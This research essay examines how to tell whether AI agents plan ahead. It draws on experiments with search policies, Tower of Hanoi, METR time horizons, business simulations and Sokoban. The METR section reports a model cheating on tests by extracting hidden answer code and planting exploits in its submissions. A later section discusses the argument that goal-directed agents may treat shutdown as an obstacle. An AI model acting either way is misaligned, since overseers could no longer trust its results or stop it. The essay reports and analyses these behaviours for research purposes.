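- *Beam search* keeps the eight partial routes with the best total scores so far.
- *Lookahead* simulates two moves for each option and adds up the scores.
- *FLARE*, their own method, simulates 16 routes of up to three moves. A language model judges each route as a whole, and the judgements count towards the value of the first move. FLARE then makes one move and starts again.

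They also searched the graph for traps at the first move. A move counted as a trap if it had one of the best immediate scores but led somewhere much worse than another available move did, such as a region from which the agent could no longer reach the answer. They identified the traps from the graph and the scores, without running any of the policies. Across three sets of questions, the policies behaved as follows:

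| Policy | Average step of the first error | Fell into a trap at the first move | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1.6 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 2.8 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into traps even more often than the single-step policy, because it keeps eight routes open but ranks them by the same immediate scores instead of looking ahead. When Wang and colleagues then forced a correct first move, all the policies did about equally well afterwards. When they forced a trap, all of them failed. Most of the difference between the policies therefore came from the first choice.

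These results support the claim that greedy policies do badly when the right step looks worse than a wrong one. But avoiding one trap is weak evidence that an agent looks ahead, because the lookahead policy avoided the trap 76% of the time and the single-step policy 44% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.7.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that the ordinary step-by-step reasoning of language models is a greedy policy. Their experiment does not show this, because the single-step policy was greedy by design. A model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it acts may compare outcomes several moves ahead. The table is more useful as a set of reference patterns. An unknown agent that avoids most traps and makes its first error late resembles the lookahead policies, whatever produces that behaviour. Most of the experiments used models from the Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o families, which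 are now old.

The paper also proves that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly. The proof uses a choice between two moves. The first has the higher immediate score but leads to no reward, while the second leads to a reward of size *M* one step later. A greedy policy takes the first move and gets nothing, however large *M* is, but a policy that checks what follows each move gets *M*. Beam search fails in the same way if there are more high-scoring dead ends than the beam can hold.

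In the proof, the immediate score may carry no information about later rewards. But after enough training, a score can reflect what usually follows a move, as it did for Lind's simulated ravens. An agent can then just take the move with the highest score.

Wang and colleagues tested FLARE, which searches explicitly, on ALFWorld. This is a text game about household chores in which some reasonable-looking actions lead to dead ends. FLARE succeeded in 77.8% of the tasks. A language model trained by reinforcement learning, which thought before acting but did no explicit search, succeeded in 77.4%, a difference of less than one task out of 200. A basic step-by-step agent succeeded in 61.3%. Wang and colleagues describe the trained model's lookahead as "partial", and it may well have done some in its reasoning. But its success rate alone is not enough to tell it apart from FLARE, or from a model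 that had only learned good habits.

### Carrying out a plan without making one

An agent can also complete a long task without planning if it is given the steps and rarely makes a mistake in carrying them out. A long chain of steps magnifies any difference in reliability, whatever the cause. Suppose two clerks follow the same written instructions, one getting 99% of the steps right and the other 99.9%. Over 1,000 steps, the second is about 8,500 times more likely to finish without a mistake, although neither plans anything.

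Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured execution separately from planning. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task has long chains of dependent steps but requires no foresight, because the words the model receives are the plan.

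All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the first group, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, because the models became less accurate as they went on. If accuracy stays constant at *p* and mistakes aren't corrected, the chance of a run without mistakes falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. That chance would reach 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, and after about 693 at 99.9%.

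Sinha and colleagues considered whether this happened because the growing text was harder to handle or because the models were reacting to their own earlier mistakes. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of errors with more errors.

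Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also do far more steps in one go. Without a written reasoning trace, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are all improvements in execution. Sinha and colleagues note that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world tasks, which involve more kinds of action and more ways to go wrong.

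Self-conditioning also complicates the evidence from recovery. An agent that fails to recover after its first error may have reached a point where the task can't be finished, or the error in its record may be causing further errors. In the knowledge-graph tasks, researchers could check the graph to see whether a route to the answer remained. In less structured tasks, they could start a fresh copy of the agent from the situation after the first error, with no record of the mistake. If the fresh copy finishes the task, then the task could still be completed, and the original agent's failure is weak evidence about how well it had planned.

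A striking example of success without foresight is a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed it without a wrong move using GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that doesn't write long reasoning traces. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new positions.

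The system asked for each move at least three times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers are the same, an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

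If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong and a move needs a three-vote lead to be accepted, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion. The system would complete all million moves without an error about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, it would almost certainly make an error within the first 10,000 moves. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they mostly were. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model got no step wrong both times.

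Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied the strategy, to separate the ability to follow clear instructions from the insight needed to find a solution. Any foresight in the solution was therefore already in the strategy before the first move. The million correct moves provide almost no evidence of planning, because a system that follows a rule and checks its work would produce them about as reliably as one that looks ahead.

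### What a failure shows

Failure on an unforgiving task is weaker evidence than success. The planning robot sinks in 40% of its attempts and the greedy robot in 99.9%, so a sinking is only about 2.5 times as likely if the robot is greedy. This assumes that the robot sinks only when it chooses the wrong floe. If it also slips now and then, a sinking is even weaker evidence of greed.

The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to interpret failures. Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World puzzles of increasing size. Developers have since replaced all three of these models. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning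 traces, although they had room for longer ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the tests were at fault. A Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so a full list of moves fits within the 64,000-token limit for 12 disks but not for 13. Some models wrote that they were stopping early to keep the answer short. The River Crossing problems with six or more pairs of people had no solution because the boat was too small. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. Lawsen described these tests as preliminary and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing.

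Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. In a revised version, they dropped Tower of Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks and River Crossing problems with six or more pairs. But they pointed out that the models started to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, so early that the limit cannot explain it.

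*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggests that a model may give up and write less because it predicts that a complete answer won't fit within its output limit. If so, writing less would require some foresight, even though people took it as a sign that the models weren't planning. However, a learned habit of cutting long lists short would produce the same behaviour.

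In another experiment from *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, but the models failed at roughly the same puzzle sizes as before, in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. If the difficulty had been finding a plan, supplying one should have helped. Sinha and colleagues attribute the failures to execution, pointing out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. Shojaee and colleagues also describe the result as a limitation in following logical steps, though they think this casts doubt on the models' reasoning in general. On either interpretation, a wrong move deep into a long Tower of Hanoi solution is weak evidence about whether the model can plan.

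The failures on River Crossing are harder to dismiss, because the solution for three pairs of people takes only 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four. The same model could almost always solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing problems are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training. If so, it may have solved the Tower of Hanoi by using a familiar method rather than by working out a plan. But it could also have failed at River Crossing for another reason, such as losing track of who was on which bank.

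The models can write the program that Lawsen asked for, which solves the Tower of Hanoi at any size. This supports the view that long lists of moves were the problem, but it doesn't settle the matter in the models' favour either, because the solution is a standard programming exercise that a model can write from memory.

In more realistic tasks, planning mistakes do seem to matter. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures came to dominate.

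In this scheme, "planning error" describes what went wrong in the run, which may not be the cause. In one example, an agent had to find the highest-rated answer on a page but forgot to switch the sorting from "New" to "Top". An agent with a good plan could leave out that step. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* acknowledges that the categories overlap and that a planning failure can stem from forgetting a constraint.

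### Task designs that hold up

A good test of foresight makes execution easy, so that success depends mostly on choosing well. In Checkers Jumping, for example, software could track the board, list the legal moves and carry out the agent's choice, leaving the agent with little to do except avoid dead ends. If the agent has to track the board itself, researchers can ask it for the new position along with each move, as *LEAD* (2026) does for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. They can then tell a bad choice from a good choice followed by a mistake in updating the board.

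They can also measure the remaining execution errors by giving the agent the correct route and counting how often it still fails. Suppose the robot crosses the ice in 57% of attempts when it chooses its own route and in 95% when it is given the correct one. If choosing and execution fail independently, it chose a fully correct route in about 0.57/0.95, or 60%, of its attempts. Over ten choices, that is about 95% accuracy per choice. The harness should either prevent the agent from undoing moves and retrying or count these as failures, since otherwise trial and error could be mistaken for foresight.

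Pairing the problems controls for many of the heuristics that make an ordinary success uninformative. Suppose researchers draw two maps of the ice that are identical near the robot but differ several floes ahead. A wide crack blocks the northern route on one map and the southern route on the other, so the right first step is different. The robot sees the whole map before it sets out, but if it judges only by the nearby ice, it will go north with the same probability, *q*, on both maps. It then gets both maps right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%, however well it judges nearby ice. A planner that is right 95% of the time on each map gets both right about 90% of the time.

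With ten choices arranged as five such pairs, the planner gets all ten right 60% of the time, and the best local heuristic does so 0.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore back above 600, after falling to 1.7 in an ordinary crossing against a heuristic that was right on 90% of choices.

Researchers can also estimate how far ahead the robot looks by moving the crack further away. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* uses this idea in a proof about tasks in which two routes look exactly the same for *k* steps and differ only at the next one. An agent that looks no more than *k* steps ahead cannot tell which route is better and has to rely on its immediate score. If an agent chooses well when the difference is up to five steps away and no better than chance beyond that, it probably looks about five steps ahead. The routes should be equally easy to follow at every distance, because otherwise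 worse choices at longer distances might only reflect more slips along the way.

By these standards, the knowledge-graph traps are a fairly good test of planning, because the researchers know where each move leads and the routes are too short for execution errors to accumulate. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test, since a simple rule solves it, and the running-total task doesn't test planning at all.

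The paired maps still do not rule out one explanation other than planning. A robot that has crossed thousands of similar maps may have learned the rule "if there is a crack in the north, start south". The robot passes the test because the rule uses the distant crack, but it does not work out what would happen on either route. Researchers can make this explanation less likely by varying what blocks the way, with a current or a sleeping walrus colony on some maps, so that the robot has to combine facts it has never met together.

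## Long tasks and long simulations

The robot crossing the ice had only ten choices to make, while AI agents now work for hours on software and run imaginary companies for hundreds of simulated days. A long run does not by itself show that an agent plans, because the robot whose only rule is to walk north can also keep going for years. The strength of the evidence depends on what the agent encountered during the run and on how long an agent without foresight would have lasted at the same task.

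### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The model then tries every task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, measured in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

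METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR leaves out jobs that are long only because they repeat. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a clerk who spends two days copying 2,000 invoices would not be doing a two-day task.

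That rule excludes one easy way to work for a long time without planning, but others remain. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. The agent has to remember its earlier attempts and respond sensibly to each new problem, but it could do both without thinking several fixes ahead.

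METR's estimates have risen quickly. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and GPT-5 one of 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that the suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. When a model solves nearly every task, the point where its curve falls to 50% depends on a handful of very long ones, so one or two results can move it by many hours.

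The estimate also depends on what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result varied greatly with how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. That kind of success is no evidence that the agent could have planned its way through the intended task. In another, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. This may be better evidence of foresight than an honest solution, because the agent did something early on that would help it only later. But it could also be a trick the model learned in training.

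METR has since changed its tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In the most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

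None of this measures planning directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A model could improve in all these ways without planning further ahead.

### What the success curve can reveal

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. If λ is this failure rate, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is

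*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*).

At the 50% horizon, written *T*₅₀, this chance is one half, so λ = ln 2/*T*₅₀. Putting that back into the formula gives

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

This is the chain of equally reliable steps from the previous section, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. To find the 80% horizon, set *S*(*t*) to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

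*T*₈₀ = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 × *T*₅₀.

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) set out METR's figures for GPT-5 when they appeared. Those figures do not fit this ratio well, and METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite fit it much worse.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant failure rate | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
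|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Both models fail on fairly short tasks more often than Ord's model predicts from their success on long ones. There are more ordinary explanations for this pattern than an ability, such as planning, that helps mainly on the longest tasks.

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate throughout each task, but the rate is higher for half the tasks, so its 50% horizon is 20 hours on the easier half and 30 minutes on the harder half. Averaged over both halves, its success rate falls to 80% at 21 minutes and to 50% at 118 minutes. The ratio of these two times is 0.18, the same as GPT-5's, although Ord's model holds exactly on each half.

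METR's results show that difficulty varies this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined the chance of success, GPT-5 would have had the same result in all six runs on about 3% to 7% of these tasks, rather than two-thirds.

Mixed difficulty also makes an agent seem to become more reliable as it works. Runs on tasks that do not suit the agent mostly fail early, so the runs still going after several hours are mostly on tasks that suit it. In the example, the overall failure rate falls from about 0.7 an hour at the start to about 0.04 an hour after four hours, although the rate for each task stays constant. Agents' measured failure rates do fall as tasks go on, and mixed difficulty could easily be the reason.

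The other explanation is the curve that METR fits. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which can be written

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)ᵏ).

The fit estimates *T*₅₀ and *k*, which controls how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then *T*₅₀/4^(1/*k*), so the ratio between the two horizons varies with *k*. Ord's ratio of 0.32 corresponds to a *k* of about 1.2, the figures for GPT-5 to 0.8, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.6. A few unexpected failures on short tasks, or successes on long ones, would flatten the curve and lower the ratio. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so a few results could have a large effect.

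Even if an agent failed at a constant rate, a logistic curve fitted to its results would also give a ratio slightly different from Ord's. The ratio is 0.25 if the curve follows the agent's results on short tasks, and 0.37 if it matches the true curve around the 50% point. The choice of curve could therefore account for about half of GPT-5's gap but only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's larger gap, most of which must come from something else, such as mixed difficulty or chance.

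Even a perfect fit to Ord's curve would not show whether an agent plans, because the curve's shape depends on how failures are spread over tasks and time, and agents can fail in the same pattern for different reasons. An agent that plans every move but makes random mistakes carrying out the plan would follow the curve. So would an agent that is given every step in advance, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi, and makes mistakes just as often. If some tasks are easier than others, both agents' curves flatten in the same way.

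### Why long tasks are harder

There are at least five explanations for why models do worse on long tasks, and each suggests a different experiment.

| What makes long tasks harder | How researchers could test it |
|---|---|
| They are less well defined, so they call for more judgement or taste | Give the agent a long task with every choice of quality already specified |
| They need specialised knowledge that the model may lack | Supply the knowledge and see whether long tasks benefit more than short ones |
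| They have more steps, each with some chance of a random mistake | Repeat the same steps from the same position and compare the errors |
| They produce unfamiliar situations and a record of mistakes that prompts further ones | Hand the half-finished work to a fresh copy of the agent with a clean record |
| They require the agent to manage its time and resources and to abandon failing approaches | Change the time or computing budget at the start and see whether the agent divides its work differently |

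Only the last of these is mainly about planning. A person can often write a simple function in one go, but getting the best result from eight hours of machine-learning experiments requires deciding how much time and computing power to spend on each attempt. Models often misjudge how long their work takes, or persist with an approach that is not working. An agent that planned better might complete longer tasks, but a longer horizon alone does not show which of the five difficulties the agent has overcome.

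The weak results on METR's new open-ended tasks support the explanation about judgement, although those tasks may also need knowledge that the models lack. Lack of knowledge seems less likely to explain failures on METR's older tasks, since models know a lot about software and machine learning. Past mistakes may also matter less than they did, since the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested were unaffected by wrong answers in their record.

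Differences between laboratory tasks and ordinary work make the time horizon even harder to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Real projects are messier and involve more context, so the slower growth could reflect worse planning, but also poor judgement or missing information. Chen and colleagues also report that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

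### Early costs and late payoffs

Tasks where an agent has to accept a loss now to gain something later are better tests of planning, because a greedy agent should do badly at them. Running a business involves many such choices.

Researchers at Princeton University built CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes the design and results. The company starts with one million dollars and no customers, and the score is the cash left at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research, manages capacity and support, and negotiates with large customers.

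The agent pays most costs immediately, while revenue arrives only on billing dates and research takes days or weeks to finish. Poor service may go unnoticed until customers start to leave. The agent cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network. Competitors and the wider economy also keep changing.

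Only three of the fourteen models finished any run with more money than they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in its other two runs. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to finish ahead more than once, but it refused to continue in one run, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered some requests in its place in the other two.

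The researchers also wrote a simple program that never calls a language model. It uses fixed prices and quotas, concentrates advertising and development on a few kinds of customer, and adjusts capacity to match recent use. It finished with $15.76 million, more than eleven of the fourteen models did.

This result greatly weakens any inference that a profitable agent is planning. The program does not compare possible futures, yet it survives all 500 days and multiplies its starting money almost sixteen times. If an agent that plans would always finish above $1 million, the likelihood ratio for that result is 1, because the program does so too. Only a score well above $15.76 million could favour planning over these particular rules, and a better set of rules might score higher. The researchers estimate that the highest achievable score is roughly $2.2 billion, which leaves a lot of room for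 better rules as well as better plans. It would also be fairer to compare the program with each model's typical run than with its best of three.

However, the program is an imperfect stand-in for an agent without foresight. Somebody had to choose its prices and decide which customers to pursue, and the people who designed the simulation may have had a good idea of what would work, while the agents had to learn from experience. Some of the program's success may therefore come from planning that the people who wrote it did beforehand. Its success shows that an agent can do well in CEO-Bench without looking ahead during the run, but not that an agent could discover the right rules without looking ahead.

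The models' actions during their runs are more informative than their final balances. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own simulation of groups of customers to predict future cash flow, though it still lost all its customers partway through the run. If it used the forecasts to compare options, this comes close to the second condition for planning, evaluating options by their predicted consequences. To check the third condition, researchers could alter a forecast before the agent reads it and see whether its spending changes accordingly.

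The researchers also found that the models that did best tended to predict cash flow over the next four weeks more accurately, detect competitors' moves sooner, and write more if-then scenarios in their notes. Counting if-then scenarios measures written plans, which an agent may not follow. Since so few models succeeded, these correlations could also mean that stronger models are better in general.

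Shortening the simulation to 50 days did not help much, and only GPT-5.5 made a profit. A shorter run might be easier for models that cannot look far ahead, but it also leaves less time for early spending to pay off, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how far ahead they look.

Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, has a similar structure. An agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and receives a score based on its final bank balance. It has to buy stock in anticipation of demand, but it could do much of this without foresight by simply reordering whatever runs low. The Princeton researchers also criticised the original Vending-Bench because its suppliers were language models, which could reward an agent for unrealistic promises. An agent could then reach a high balance through persuasion. CEO-Bench uses fixed rules to avoid this problem.

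### Preparing before the need arises

A more specific signature than a high final score is preparation for a future need, as in the spoon test.

In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 14 agents in a shared survival game for seven hours. Each agent used a different language model with the same harness. The agents gathered food, made equipment, built shelters and fought through dungeons. The changes they made by using resources or building things persisted. An agent could act directly or write programs that kept running between calls to the model.

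Most agents were better at dealing with trouble than at preparing for it. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some and ate it. But 12 of the 14 agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and most of those 12 got no further than the second dungeon floor. Claude Opus 5.5 filled all five slots, made eight kinds of equipment and reached the fifth floor. It also beat two bosses (powerful enemies), and only one other agent beat any.

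Making armour before entering a dungeon looks more like planning than eating when starving, which only meets a present need. But the link between preparation and success in *ASIWorld* comes from a single run. A more capable model might make better equipment and also fight better, without making the equipment for the sake of the fights. Kimi K3 made a highest-grade weapon late in the run and never got past the first floor. The game also has a guide and gives hints about next steps, so an agent might make armour because it comes next in a list.

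Other behaviour is hard to explain by a lack of foresight alone. Five agents finished all 37 pieces of a shelter, which took hundreds of actions. The guide's page on building also explained how to fit a lock, which needs only two units of wood and one of stone. Three agents fitted it, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on as soon as the counter showed 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept agents working on the shelter, and that these two lost track of the lock because it had no counter. If so, some of the persistence that looks like commitment to a plan was due to the counter.

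The amount of activity was also a poor guide. Gemini 4 Argon took 1,935 actions in its whole run and built and locked a complete shelter, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 13,117 and built one piece. The stronger agents often spent a long time reading guides and correcting their programs, then progressed in a burst. Writing a program that will save work over the next few hours is a kind of preparation, although an agent trained on programming may do it out of habit.

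A better version of the experiment would compare two worlds, one with extreme cold in its dungeon and the other with poison. The agent would learn about the danger early and could gather supplies only before going in. An agent preparing for the danger ahead would pack warm clothes for the cold dungeon and an antidote for the poisonous one, while an agent that always collected the best equipment available would pack the same things for both.

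### Repairing an earlier mistake

Over a long task, an agent will probably make mistakes that it does not notice immediately. If it has a plan, it may expect the work to look a certain way at each stage, and a mismatch could alert it to an earlier mistake. An agent that only reacts to what is in front of it should tend to carry on without noticing the mistake.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, tested this with agents that use desktop computers. They ran six agents on workflows that combined several tasks and required the agent to use a value found in one application correctly in another. For 619 failed runs, they identified the first mistake that the agent never undid. They then replayed each run up to that mistake, or up to 25 steps past it, and asked an agent to continue. The agent received the history, with any unrelated earlier mistakes repaired, but no warning that it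 contained an error. This gave 2,250 starting points across 100 tasks.

These mistakes are much harder to detect than the injected tool failures discussed earlier, because they produce no error message. Half of them stayed hidden for 17 steps or more. In one run, Kimi K3 failed to open a user's order history at step 3 and carried on as though it had. The error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

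When the agents resumed their own failed runs, none recognised the problem more than 44.0% of the time at any of the six distances from the mistake. None completed more than 25.5% of the tasks at any distance, even with three attempts at each task. Runs in which the agent noticed the error succeeded only slightly more often than the others, averaging 15.6% across agents compared with 12.2%. Agents often identified the problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

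An agent can complete many long tasks and still be poor at noticing its own errors. With three attempts at each, Kimi K3 solved 66.9% of a set of tasks from the beginning, but it recognised only 7.8% to 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. These figures probably underestimate how often it recovers in general, because Hu and colleagues took the starting points from runs that had already failed, which leaves out every mistake that the agent corrected the first time.

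The agents' limited memory makes the failures harder to interpret. Agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so the one showing the mistake dropped out of view between 20 and 25 steps after it. Over the same interval, GPT-5.5's rate of recognising errors rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its task completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences had become easier to see while the cause had become harder to find. An agent with a good plan could fail in the same way if it could no longer see where its work had departed from the plan.

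Successful recovery from mistakes is not strong evidence of planning either. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 8,577 examples of recovery, and its average rate of recognising errors rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training on a similar amount of successful work raised it to only 23.6%. The model may have learned to compare its work with its goal, or it may have picked up a habit of rechecking certain things. Researchers could test this by placing equally visible mistakes in work that the rest of the task will use and in work that it will not. An agent that looks ahead should prioritise the mistakes that will cause trouble later, while one with a general habit of checking should repair both kinds equally often.

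### From long tasks to goals

Some writers on AI safety argue that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to pursue goals are largely the same thing. Long projects rarely go as expected, and an agent that changed its aim at every setback would not finish them. An agent that finishes from many starting points and despite many obstacles must keep steering towards a particular result. On this view, that pattern is what it means to want something in the behavioural sense, whatever is happening inside the agent. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense.

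According to this argument, wanting is a matter of degree. Current agents may show little of it because they are still poor at long tasks, and would show more as they improve. Another part of the argument is that an agent may pursue a different result from the one its developers trained it to pursue. For example, people evolved to want food and friendship, which once helped them to have descendants, but many now use contraception. If an agent becomes good at getting round obstacles in general, it may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

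One objection is that the central claim is close to a definition. If wanting an outcome just means reliably bringing it about despite obstacles, then any agent that does so wants the outcome, and we learn nothing more from its success about how it works. The robot that follows the bank to a bridge and then turns north again would want to reach the Pole in this sense, even though it has not planned its route.

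The argument also depends on the tasks containing real obstacles. Many benchmark tasks are self-contained and fairly predictable, so an agent can finish them by doing familiar things reliably. Kimi K3 is a difficult case for the argument because it completed many long tasks but seldom noticed when its work had gone off course. A defender could reply that more open-ended work would expose this weakness, and that agents will have to overcome it to succeed at such work. That is plausible, but it makes the argument more a prediction about future agents than an inference from the long tasks agents complete today.

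An agent's persistence sometimes comes partly from its harness. In *ASIWorld*, every agent received a short prompt at fixed intervals to continue, and other harnesses retry failed steps automatically. The combined system may keep returning to its goal even if the model would have stopped or moved on to something else on its own. For some safety questions, the behaviour of the whole system matters most. But testing whether the model itself has lasting goals would require removing the prompts and retries and checking whether it still pursues them.

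Persistence within a task also does not show that an agent will pursue the same aim outside it. An agent may work around every obstacle to finishing some software because its instructions say to finish it, yet stop willingly when a user cancels the job. The argument about shutdown applies only if the agent also treats the cancellation as an obstacle. Researchers could test this by cancelling a long task at different stages and recording whether the agent stops and whether it had already taken steps that would make it harder to stop.

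## Thinking time and depth of lookahead

An agent that plans should choose better when it has longer to compute before it acts, because working out where several options lead takes time. For example, a robot with a map can use an extra hour to trace another route and discover that it ends at open water, while the hour makes no difference to a robot whose only rule is to walk north. Researchers can look for this effect by delaying an agent's first move and counting how often it then succeeds.

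### Forced waiting in Sokoban

Most of these experiments use Sokoban. In the usual research version, the player moves around a walled eight-by-eight grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is on the far side. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner that isn't a target makes the level impossible to solve.

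A push that looks like progress can also make a level unsolvable. Suppose a target is at a bend in a corridor, and the other boxes are beyond the bend. Pushing a box onto the target earns a point at once, but the box is then stuck in the corner, and the player can't get past it to the others.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels by trial and reward, without building in a search procedure. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it keeps an internal memory and updates it at every step of the game, so it can carry unfinished work from one step to the next. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should count as planning, and decided to judge by behaviour alone. In their view, an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little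 data, and make good use of extra thinking time.

The network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on 10,000 levels, its success rate was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. A network with good general rules for pushing boxes might do all this without planning. A network with no memory between steps solved 96% of the same test levels.

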